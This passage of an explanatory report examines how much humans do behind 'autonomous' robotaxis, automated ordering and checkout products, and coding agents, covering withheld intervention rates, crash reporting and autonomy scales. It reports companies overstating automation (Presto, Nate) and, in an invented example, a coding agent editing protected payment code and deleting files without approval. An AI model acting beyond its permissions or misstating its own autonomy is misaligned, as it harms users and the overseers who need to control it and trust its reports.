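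Adding people would help most with the hotline. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, and a software update for dark traffic lights doesn't meet that requirement. Even before the blackout, during an emergency activation on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response.

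California now collects some data on such events, but its rules would miss most of the stops during the December blackout. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says companies must report each "immobilization" and whether it involved several of their cars at once. A stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. By that definition, the blackout produced roughly 60 immobilizations. The other 1,500 or so stops, including every car that waited for an assistant and then drove on, would go unreported.

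### Cruise, China and drones

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The next month, The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers for every vehicle. Cruise told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. These figures differ by a factor of more than 20, but both can be true because the newspaper counted operations staff in general and the company counted only remote assistants.

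Cruise disclosed a figure that Waymo has not, and it makes the operator ratio far more informative. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. With 15 to 20 cars each, the assistants would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time. They would have had plenty of spare capacity for a surge in requests at the low end of that range, but very little at the high end.

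According to the newsletter that Human Progress reprints, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly for road safety and partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but have since relaxed the requirement. Pony.ai, one of the country's main robotaxi companies, reported one operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and was aiming for one for every 30 by the end of that year.

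The newsletter's conclusion that Waymo, at 1 to 43, is well ahead of Pony.ai, at 1 to 20, rests on a shaky comparison. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, writes that remote staff at two other Chinese operators, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, can drive the cars. Someone who may have to drive can't cover as many vehicles as someone who answers questions, however good the software is. The newsletter also doesn't explain whether Pony.ai counts its whole fleet or only the cars in service. If it counts only the cars in service, its ratio should be compared with Waymo's estimated 1 to 23, which removes most of the gap.

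Part 107, the US regulation for small drones that took effect in 2016, forbids a person to act as pilot for more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration. This limit fits the fan-out formula, because the regulation also normally requires someone to keep the drone in sight, which leaves a neglect time close to zero.

The waivers allow some of the highest ratios of machines to operators. In a drone light show, one pilot may be responsible for hundreds of aircraft that follow preprogrammed paths over cleared ground. The drones make almost no decisions. One person can oversee them because the organisers have removed nearly everything that could require a decision, which a robotaxi company can't do on a city street.

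## Counting interventions: why published rates are scarce and hard to compare

An intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by an amount of work, such as miles, trips or tasks. It measures how often people step in, which an operator-to-machine ratio does not. Senator Markey asked seven companies for such a rate in February 2026, and none provided one.

### Seven replies without a rate

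Question 1(c) in Markey's letters of 3 February asked how often remote assistance sessions take place, for example per vehicle-mile or per trip, and what proportion of them lead to "human input that alters the vehicle's driving plan". With both figures, a reader could distinguish a fleet whose staff mostly confirm the cars' driving plans from one whose staff often change them.

Markey published the replies in a single file, which opens with Interiano's letter for Aurora. Each company avoided the figures in its own way.

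| Company | What it offered in place of a rate | Reason for withholding one |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies" | None specific to the question; it calls operational details proprietary |
| May Mobility | The rate is "continually changing" | The numbers could mislead, and they are confidential |
| Motional | A change in the mix of requests since 2022 | None |
| Nuro | Its software handles the "vast majority" of driving scenarios | Security, privacy and trade secrets |
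| Tesla | Nothing; its letter goes from question 1(b) to 1(d) | Trade secrets, for unanswered questions in general |
| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen | The raw number is "not material", and the data are a trade secret |
| Zoox | An explanation of when its cars ask for help | None |

Markey's office wrote to the companies again, and in March several of them added details about how long a message takes to reach their staff. Zoox gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds, and May Mobility gave one of 500. The companies still didn't supply a rate for how often their staff help.

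Motional came closest to giving a number. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. Motional presents this as a sign of better software, which is plausible for that type of obstacle, but the total number of interactions can't be worked out from the share alone. Suppose Motional had 1,000 interactions over a fixed distance in 2022, 900 of them about obstacles. If the other 100 stayed constant, a 6% share now would mean a total of about 106. If the 900 stayed constant and the others increased, the total would be 15,000.

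Waymo's two reasons for withholding the data are hard to reconcile. In its letter, the company calls the raw number of requests immaterial to understanding how its driving system performs, then warns that the data would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. If competitors could learn about that progress from the data, a senator could too. Waymo is right that raw requests exaggerate human involvement, since its software settles most of them before anyone answers. But it could instead publish the number of answered requests, which it must have because it logs every interaction between an assistant and a car.

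Markey's office is only partly right that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, because the rate also depends on when a car is set to request help. A car that requests help at the slightest uncertainty will have a higher rate than an identical car that does so only when it is stuck, and it may well be safer. Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed. If the public took a low rate as the mark of a good robotaxi, a company could quickly lower its rate by making its cars request help less often.

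### May Mobility's case against publishing

Only May Mobility argued that a figure could mislead because of how companies count. It wrote that its session rate changes with its technology, that past results don't indicate future performance, and that without standard definitions the numbers "aren't comparable".

Published rates are hard to compare, and to some extent they would be even if everyone counted the same events. If a taxi averaging 10 mph and a freeway truck travelling at 60 mph each request help once an hour, the taxi makes one request every 10 miles and the truck makes one every 60. The truck looks six times better per mile, although the two keep a remote assistant equally busy.

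The argument is much weaker as a reason for secrecy. The lack of a standard is a reason to write one, and the industry seems able to do so. Its own consortium published an agreed account of remote assistance in 2023, and deciding what counts as a session is hardly more difficult. A company also doesn't have to wait for the standard. It can publish a rate along with what it counted, and readers can then at least follow that company over time. Cruise did something close to this in 2023 when it disclosed how much of the time its cars were getting remote help. If the rate changes quickly, the company can date it and update it often.

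May Mobility also calls the rate confidential business information, and a common definition wouldn't resolve that objection. A law requiring every company to publish its rate might, because each company would learn as much about its competitors as it revealed about itself.

### One invented day under four definitions

The definition of an intervention can change a rate far more than any plausible difference between two companies' software could. Suppose a company's 100 robotaxis drive 20,000 miles and complete 2,000 trips in a day.

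The cars send 1,000 requests for help. In 800 cases the software resolves the problem before anyone replies, for example when a car asks about a van in its lane and the van pulls away. Human assistants answer the other 200. They agree with the car's proposed plan in 120 cases and change it in 80, perhaps by sending the car around the block. Two of those 80 cars remain stuck, and a remote driver moves them a few metres.

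| What the company counts | Events | Miles per event | Events per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Requests that a person answered | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Answers that changed the plan | 80 | 250 | 4 |
| Remote driving | 2 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

The company could truthfully advertise one intervention every 10,000 miles, while a critic could point out that the same cars, on the same day, requested help every 20 miles, which is 500 times as often.

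Mixed definitions can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival's staff have to change the plan 160 times over the same distance, twice as often as the first company's. If the rival publishes that figure, one intervention every 125 miles, and the first company publishes its requests, one every 20 miles, the rival looks about six times better even though its cars need more correction.

The number of requests sent shows how often the software is unsure, and the number answered shows how much work the staff do. The count of changed plans comes closest to measuring how much the driving depends on people, but it misses cars that moved only because a person approved their plans. Suppose that 50 of the 120 cars whose proposals the assistants accepted would not have moved without approval. Markey's wording would probably leave them out because their plans didn't change. Adding them raises the count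 from 80 to 130, or one every 154 miles.

A company also has to decide what counts as one event. If a car waits behind a crane for ten minutes and sends a dozen requests about it, the company could record twelve interventions or one.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, California collected figures that looked like an intervention rate. Under rules from 2018, companies testing self-driving cars in the state had to report their autonomous miles and "disengagements" each year, with the reason for each disengagement. According to the California State Assembly's hearing paper, a disengagement happened when the autonomous mode switched off because of a failure, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. In a car without a driver, it meant switching off the technology for the safety of the occupants or the public.

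Miles per disengagement couldn't be used to rank the companies, because a takeover counted as a disengagement only if safety "required" it, which is a judgement. Suppose two companies' test drivers each take over 100 times in 10,000 miles. If one company decides that all 100 takeovers were necessary and the other decides that 90 were overcautious, the first reports a disengagement every 100 miles and the second reports one every 1,000. Companies also chose where to test, and drivers have fewer reasons to take over on quiet suburban streets than in the middle of San Francisco.

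The reports also left out the most mature service because they covered only testing permits. Once a company obtained a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, it stopped reporting disengagements for the miles it drove under that permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while all the companies together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

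Disengagement counts did not measure remote help, because the software stays on when a remote assistant suggests a path. A car could have received such advice on every trip and gone the whole year without a disengagement.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles abolished the reports on 28 April 2026 and now requires other data:

- **Immobilizations:** a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane until someone retrieves or drives it.
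- **System failures:** a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the software from driving reliably.
- **Hard braking:** on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, a car in autonomous mode slows by 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) or more, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second.
- **Miles:** the total distance the vehicles travelled.

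Instruments can measure every part of the braking rule, so it avoids the old system's reliance on judgement, but it applies only to cars under testing permits. The other measures also cover commercial services, so the state can calculate immobilizations per mile for Waymo's paid rides, which it couldn't do under the old system.

Officials will learn little about remote help from the new data. For each immobilization, a company must report how many minutes the car stood still before a person drove it and what the company tried first. Those attempts may include remote advice, so officials will see some of the cases in which advice failed, but not those in which it worked. On the invented day, the company would file at most two reports, for the two cars that a remote driver moved, and none for the other 998 requests. The measure of system failures also leaves out remote help, because it counts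 only takeovers by test drivers.

Immobilization reports would be most informative about a company that drives its cars remotely in ordinary service. Of the seven, only Tesla says it does. But Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides in California (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, in the newsletter Motorhead, 2026), and a car with an employee at the wheel falls outside the definition.

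### Tesla's remote drivers in federal crash reports

Federal records do include crashes involving Tesla's remote driving. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. The order covers even minor collisions, including some in which the robotaxi only bumped into an object.

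Here are the five crashes with a remote driver that Lambert had counted by October 2026.

| Date and place | What the remote driver did | Speed | Did Tesla code the driver as remote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Mounted a curb and hit a metal fence, after the safety monitor could not get the car to proceed | 8 mph | No |
| January 2026, Austin | Hit a temporary barricade at a construction site | About 9 mph | No |
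| May 2026, Houston | Hit a tree stump | 2 mph | Yes |
| August 2026, Dallas | Touched a parked SUV while squeezing past a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph | Yes |
| August 2026, Austin | Hit a dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph | Yes |

All five speeds are below the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Markey, and at least four of the cars had no passengers. By late November, Motorhead's count of remote-driving crashes was still five, out of 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. The newsletter also went through more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021 and found none that described a remote employee driving. Regular remote driving would probably have shown up in that many reports, so this supports the two companies' statements that their staff don't do it, but it doesn't show how often those staff give advice.

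Lambert writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, and Loynds (2026) repeated the point in November in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. This is necessarily true, because a takeover appears in the crash reports only if there is a crash. Five crashes would be one in ten remote drives if Tesla's staff had driven remotely 50 times, and one in 10,000 if they had done so 50,000 times, but the crash reports would look the same. NHTSA warns that companies need not report their mileage or how many vehicles they operate, so its counts are not adjusted for either.

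The reports do set a minimum for the rate of remote driving. Three of the five crashes happened after Tesla began running cars without safety monitors, and Motorhead puts the distance those cars covered by the end of September at nearly two million miles. Tesla's staff must therefore have driven remotely at least once every 650,000 miles or so. The real rate, which only Tesla knows, is presumably much higher.

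Even the share of remote drives that end in a crash would need careful interpretation. In four of the five narratives, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the employee took control. These employees were driving in places, some very tight, that the software had already failed to get through, so there is no reason to expect their record to match that of ordinary driving.

Rates are also hard to compare when fleets are small, because a single crash can change them sharply. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed four new crash reports in July, including one for the Houston collision. Electrek (2026) cites a tracker that put Tesla's active fleet at about 16 cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. Austin had two of the four crashes and the other cities had one each, so Houston's rate per car was nearly three times Austin's,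 though it would have been zero without that one crash.

The reports have a field for the type of driver or operator, but Tesla didn't mark a remote driver in the first two cases involving one. Those drivers appear only in the written narratives, which companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Tesla did so until May 2026, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Outsiders couldn't learn until then that a remote employee had driven a robotaxi into a fence ten months earlier.

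The field is imprecise even when companies fill it in. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* gives the definitions as they stood just before an amendment in June 2025. The code "Remote" covered anyone outside the vehicle who was "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance". Someone who steered the car into an obstacle would have had the same code as someone who could only have responded to its requests for help. In its 2026 notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA seeks approval to collect crash reports for three more years, so the distinction will matter for some time.

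Motorhead finds it odd that Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes although a person was driving. The 30-second window probably explains this. Under the same definitions, companies had to report the highest level of automation in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so the system still counted as engaged if an employee took control ten seconds before impact. The window may also exclude some crashes, because the order does not seem to cover those in which an employee had been driving with the software off for more than 30 seconds. At 10 mph, a car covers about 130 metres in that time, which is probably further than most of Tesla's remote drives.

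### One wrong answer about a school bus

In the most troubling known case of remote help, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. Students were boarding the bus at the time, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the case. The help was advice, and there was apparently no crash.

An event like this can go unnoticed in every count described above. Without a collision, there is no crash to report. The car kept moving, so it was not immobilized, and no remote driver was involved. An intervention rate would count it as one answered request among thousands, with the same weight as a check for a forgotten umbrella.

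Markey's second question asked for every crash, disengagement or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported no such crashes or near-misses. Aurora repeated that its staff only advise, and Tesla skipped the question. May Mobility and Zoox referred him to their federal crash reports, which don't cover near-misses. Waymo claimed confidentiality on 17 February, two weeks before the date on the safety board's page about the school bus.

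Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence, whether a slow connection delivered an outdated picture, and why the car followed the advice. Delay could explain the error if the stop sign swung out after the assistant's image was taken, but the office offers no evidence of that, and a misreading would have had the same result. The question of why the car followed the advice matters most for other robotaxis, because all seven companies rely on the car to reject dangerous advice.

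Even very accurate staff will make such errors if they answer enough questions. In one of the earlier illustrations of Waymo's staffing, assistants handled 176,400 sessions a week. If they gave the right answer in 99.9% of them, they would be wrong about 176 times a week. Most of those mistakes would cause a detour or a short wait, but a few could involve a school bus. A falling intervention rate wouldn't necessarily reduce that danger, because as software learns to handle the easy questions, the ones left for people are likely to be harder, and the share of wrong answers could rise.

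Waymo already collects some of the relevant data. It told Markey that it measures its assistants on correctness as well as speed, and that it immediately decertifies any who make a mistake until they have had more training. It could therefore report how often assistants are wrong and how often the car acts on a wrong answer. The second number would test the claim that the software catches bad advice, but none of the seven companies gave it to Markey.

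## Products sold as automated while people did the work

Robotaxi software does most of the driving, though it is unclear how much people contribute. Some other companies have sold products as automated when people were doing most or all of the work. Presto Automation did this with drive-through ordering, and US authorities allege that the founder of the shopping app Nate did it with online purchases. The cases of Amazon's checkout-free shops and a home robot whose maker openly offers remote operators are less clear-cut.

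### What happens if everyone goes home at noon

People can do work for a product sold as automated at three points. They can complete the task live, such as by typing in an order while the customer waits. They can correct a result before the customer sees it, such as by checking a receipt before the shop sends it. They can also label recordings later, marking which shopper took which item to help train the software.

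To see which kinds of human work affect how autonomous a service is, suppose that everyone behind the product stops work at noon. An order that somebody has to type in doesn't go through, and a receipt that needs checking either waits or goes out uncorrected. If only the labelling of training data stops, customers notice nothing that afternoon, because labels affect later versions of the software.

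Live completion and correction are therefore interventions, but later labelling, like reviewing a robotaxi's recordings after the trip, is not. Completion, correction and labelling can all affect privacy, because the person doing the work may see or hear the customer.

### Presto's 95%

Presto Voice takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found this claim false in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

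In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the driver's speech into text. A worker abroad, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and software turned the confirmation into speech. The system could not process an order without the worker. The driver heard a machine's voice, so little would have revealed that a person was involved.

Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. It counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in, not when Presto's workers abroad did.

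| What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|
| Orders without help from restaurant staff, as Presto told investors in January 2023 | Over 95% |
| The same measure, averaged over all restaurants using Presto's own technology, as disclosed in December 2023 | 85% |
| Orders that a remote worker entered, first version (from September 2022) | 100% |
| Orders that a remote worker entered, advanced version (piloted from June 2023) | About 70% |

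At a restaurant that did reach 95%, staff would have stepped in on five of every 100 orders, while remote workers typed in all 100. Counting only the restaurant's staff raised the apparent level of automation from zero to 95%, a bigger distortion than any in the robotaxi figures.

Some of the earlier figures described the technology of a supplier, Hi Auto, rather than Presto's own. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on Hi Auto's software. Presto passed on Hi Auto's rates of 95% to 99% without checking them independently. Presto's executives knew that human agents supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but they didn't know in detail how much.

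In October 2022 a senior executive at Presto warned colleagues against the phrase "automation rate" because it implied that there was no supervision. Another complained in January 2023 that the company was quoting its 95% figure to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected the claims only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, and it took three attempts. In October 2023 it disclosed that remote workers entered and corrected orders, but not what share of orders this involved. In November it put the share at "over 70%", which technically includes 100%, though an investor was unlikely to read it that way. In December it explained that this figure came from the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that workers handled every order at most of the others.

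According to the SEC, Presto misled investors. An analyst who covered the stock took the non-intervention rate to mean that no human was involved. The SEC's order doesn't find that Presto deceived restaurants or their customers, although some executives worried that the terms could confuse restaurants too.

The SEC ordered Presto not to break the same rules again but imposed no fine, after considering the company's poor finances and its cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. A week before the order, Presto (2025) had announced the sale of its assets to a new private company, Presto Phoenix. The legal basis is more significant than the sanction because one of the provisions Presto violated covers negligent statements, so the SEC did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

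### The allegations about Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. A shopper who found a pair of shoes on a retailer's website could press "buy" in Nate's app, and the app would supposedly choose the size, fill in the payment and delivery details, and complete the purchase. In a presentation to investors, Saniger described an assistant "able to transact online without human intervention".

In April 2025 the SEC (2025) sued Saniger and federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, alleging that people were placing the app's orders. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproven.

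The most specific example is from February 2020, when an investor asked Saniger how often a human needed to get involved. He answered that "success" ranged from 93% to 97%, and exceeded 99% for the company's target users and main sites. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time. Saniger had attached conditions to his figures, such as excluding failed credit cards and sold-out goods, but these could hardly explain so large a gap if the SEC is right.

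In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero", according to the complaint. That month, Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

An investor who tested the app wouldn't have discovered this, because a completed purchase looks the same whether software or a person makes it. The SEC says that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete their later orders promptly. Only Nate's internal records could have shown the difference, and prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. Several robotaxi companies give the same reason for withholding their intervention rates. That may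 well be true of them, but an outsider can't tell whether a company is withholding its rate because it is commercially valuable or because it is embarrassing.

In the autumn of 2021, Nate began using bots, simple programs that could complete purchases only on websites for which engineers had prepared them. The SEC alleges that these were much less advanced than the AI Saniger had advertised, which is a separate complaint from the one about hidden workers. The bots completed purchases without human labour, so the service may have become considerably more autonomous that autumn even if Saniger was still misdescribing the software.

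The news outlet The Information questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. According to *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly replied that people worked only on payment risks, data labelling, training and the completion of purchases in certain "edge cases". A fully automated service could still use people to label data, but not to complete purchases. To judge the answer, an investor would have needed to know what share of purchases people completed, which was nearly all of them if the indictment is correct.

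The charges concern investors, who lost almost all of the more than $42 million they put in. Prosecutors also say the workers were imitating what users believed software was doing, so shoppers may have been wrong about the service too. The shoppers received their goods, but a contractor completing a purchase by hand would presumably have seen the buyer's name, address and perhaps payment details.

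As of 11 June 2026, both cases were at an early stage, according to Quinn Emanuel. Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond, and the criminal court had scheduled a conference for 5 November. The firm regards this as the first case about AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. A trial would let a court decide how far liability for such claims extends.

### Amazon's 700 reviews

Shoppers in a Just Walk Out store take what they want and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and sensors record what they pick up, software works out who took which item, and Amazon sends a receipt.

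The Information reported in May 2023 that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on its cashierless checkout system as of mid-2022. They labelled footage to train the software and double-checked some purchases. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* repeats the outlet's best-known figure, about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, and reports a target of 20 to 50.

The story spread widely only in April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing the technology from its US grocery stores. By then, some retellings described workers in India watching shoppers live and ringing up their goods. Theo Wayt, who broke the original story, complained in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that it had been distorted. He noted that Amazon disputed the size of the workforce but acknowledged that its staff label footage and validate some transactions.

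Amazon (2024) called the reports untrue and wrote that its staff label data and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". That rules out staff producing receipts from live video, but not staff checking recordings and correcting receipts before they are sent.

In *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar, one of the technology's inventors, confirmed that people review some of its videos. They check a small sample for accuracy, because the system can't audit itself, and may verify a purchase when the software's confidence falls below a threshold. Kumar said that reviewers check only a "very small percentage" of videos before the receipt is issued, but declined to give the number. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high, and explained that Amazon had labelled a large share of early transactions in its big stores to train the software.

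*Is Amazon's Just Walk Out technology powered by AI*, from the Seattle public radio station KUOW, adds that customers often received their receipts hours after leaving because a reviewer was checking the footage. This is hard to reconcile with a very small percentage, unless the station was describing an earlier period or "often" is an overstatement.

The 700 reviews per 1,000 purchases therefore don't show that people handled 70% of purchases. If 30 of the reviews took place before a receipt went out and the other 670 were labelling done afterwards, at most 3% of purchases depended on a person. If 600 took place beforehand, the share could be as high as 60%, or lower if some shopping trips needed several reviews. Amazon could settle the matter by publishing the share of receipts that a person checks before the customer gets them.

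Later labelling still costs money, which an investor or a shop owner might want to know. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that planned changes to the grocery stores' layout and product range would have required significant retraining. Such a system may need people for as long as a shop keeps changing its layout or products, even if they play no part in producing each receipt.

It is less clear that Amazon misled anyone than that Presto did, because the only evidence is press reports and the company's replies, with no finding by a regulator. Critics who claimed that people ran the checkout by hand went beyond the evidence, but Amazon's written denial gave shoppers no indication that someone might check their purchases. The figure for how many purchases people checked is also old. Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh stores, but Just Walk Out operates in more than 360 locations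 belonging to other businesses, where the share of purchases checked by people could be very different.

### Who can see into the home

A shopper worried about privacy has less reason to care how soon a reviewer looks at the footage. Amazon says that Just Walk Out identifies each shopper by a temporary code and collects no biometric data, which limits the personal information the software holds. But someone labelling the video may still see the shopper's face, companions and purchases, whether a minute or a month after the receipt goes out.

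In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores. The company told buyers that NEO would do some chores by itself and that they could schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely through chores it didn't know. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot before the launch, and an operator wearing a virtual reality headset controlled it for every chore she saw. She saw a demonstration of an early model, which doesn't establish how much of the work operators do for paying customers.

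NEO's operators complete tasks live, as Presto's workers did, but 1X told customers about the operators before taking their orders. A buyer who read the terms knew that a stranger might look through the robot's cameras. 1X didn't say how many chores would need an operator, which affects both the value of the $20,000 robot and how often someone would be watching through its cameras.

At the launch, 1X said that owners would decide when an operator could connect, and could mark parts of the home off limits and have the software blur people. These controls suit live operation well, because the owner knows when a session starts and can put things away first. But blurring people wouldn't hide a letter on the table or medicine by the bed.

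The later labelling of recordings is harder for an owner to control. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said openly that the company needed data from customers' homes to improve the robot. An employee could study a recording long after a chore, even one that NEO did entirely by itself, and nothing in the room would show that anyone was looking. Strangers could see the kitchen of an owner who never schedules an operator, so a buyer needs to know both who can connect to the robot and who can watch its recordings.

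## Software agents: approvals, interruptions and claims of working unaided

Presto told investors that software took the orders, but its remote workers were typing them in. With most software agents, the customer supervises the software. A programmer who gives a coding agent a task also approves its actions, answers its questions and stops it when it goes wrong, much as a Tesla owner supervises Full Self-Driving.

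Customers can learn little about their part in the work from the word "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions that two leading developers use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls them systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. Neither definition mentions the user's role. The paper also describes a study in which participants were unsure of their role. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it.

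### Who decides when the agent stops

An agent can pause because a rule requires it or because it judges that it needs help. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls the first a checkpoint and the second an escalation. A checkpoint comes at a fixed step, however confident the agent is. A coding agent that must ask before every command is working with checkpoints, while a robotaxi's request for help is an escalation. The user can also interrupt the agent, but must be watching to do so.

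Checkpoints still work when an agent is confidently wrong, but they take up the user's attention at many harmless steps. Escalations take less attention, but an agent, like a robotaxi, can't escalate a mistake it fails to detect.

Safin and Balta add that approval has no effect on whether an action can be undone. A designer can choose whether the agent must ask before it deletes a folder, but if there is no backup, the deleted files are lost whether or not anyone approved the deletion.

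### One coding task, three settings

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes at least three permission settings for the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks before it writes to any file or runs any command. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) checks each action for signs that it could be destructive, and most actions need no human review. Another setting skips permission checks altogether. Anthropic advises against using it outside isolated environments, and the option that turns it on includes the word "dangerously", which makes the label clearer than many in this field.

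Suppose a shop's website shows some customers a delivery date that is a day early, and a developer asks the agent to fix it. The agent does the following:

- It reads 12 files, which needs no approval under any setting.
- It asks whether dates should follow the shop's time zone or the customer's.
- It tries to make five edits, one of them to payment code that the developer wants left alone.
- It runs six commands: four rounds of tests, the deletion of a folder of old test data, and the upload of the finished change to the team's shared code.

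By default, the developer gets 11 requests for approval and refuses the edit to the payment code. In auto mode, suppose the classifier holds back only the deletion, which the developer then allows. To stop the payment edit, the developer has to notice it and interrupt. With no permission checks, the deletion also goes ahead without a request for approval.

| Setting | Approvals and refusals | Answers to the agent's question | Interruptions | Human decisions |
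|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every write and command | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Auto mode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| No permission checks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under every setting, the developer changes what the agent does twice, by choosing the time zone and by protecting the payment code, and the finished website is the same. But the intervention rate per task is six times higher under the default than with no checks, because in most interventions under the default, the developer is approving something they were happy with.

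The last two rows also assume that the developer is watching. If the developer answers the question and then leaves, under the default the agent waits at its first edit. With no checks, it finishes the job, changes the payment code and uploads the result, all after one human decision.

### Two scales for the same agent

The best-known scale for software agents ranks them by what is left for the user to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. To show this, they describe how one agent would handle the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, at each of the five levels. At Level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and keeps some of the tasks. At Level 4,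 the agent displays its plan only for information and returns to the user when it needs something such as a password.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), of the oil company ExxonMobil, object in *Separating Capability from Permission* that this scale gives an organisation no procedure for choosing a level. They grade each system twice, with a capability level (C1 to C5) for what it could do and an allowed autonomy level (A1 to A5) for what it is permitted to do.

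| Level | The user's role in Feng and colleagues' scale | The person's part in Zheng and colleagues' allowed autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help | "Hands on": starts each task and corrects errors directly |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over | "Instructions on": receives advice and carries out every action |
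| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent plans and acts | "Eyes on": supervises while the agent acts |
| 4 | Approver: responds when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential | "Mind on": sets goals and limits, and does not approve single steps |
| 5 | Observer: reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | "Mind off": sets policies in advance |

In Zheng and colleagues' procedure, the capability level sets the highest level that can be allowed. Reviewers then lower the allowed level, if necessary, until the risk would be acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation should redesign the system before deploying it.

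The paper describes two systems in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run whole repairs by itself (C4), but it is allowed to work only under supervision (A3), because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The second helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but it only gives advice (A2), because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo.

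The gap between the two scales is narrower than the ExxonMobil title suggests, since Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability. The useful addition is a written reason for each decision. But A3 covers a wide range of human involvement. It requires that a person approve the agent's actions, that someone can reverse them, or that the damage can be limited in some other way. An agent could therefore be at A3 whether a person decides on every step or nobody sees the steps beforehand.

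The website task doesn't fit neatly on Feng and colleagues' scale either. A developer who must approve every edit doesn't match their "approver", despite the name, because they regard an agent that has to consult its user before each action as having low autonomy. Auto mode comes closest to their Level 4. With no permission checks, the developer resembles their "observer" but can still redirect the agent, whereas their observer can only switch it off. Safin and Balta adapted the same five levels but let the observer intervene, so "observer" varies in meaning even among researchers who share a scale.

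### Is someone who accepts everything an approver?

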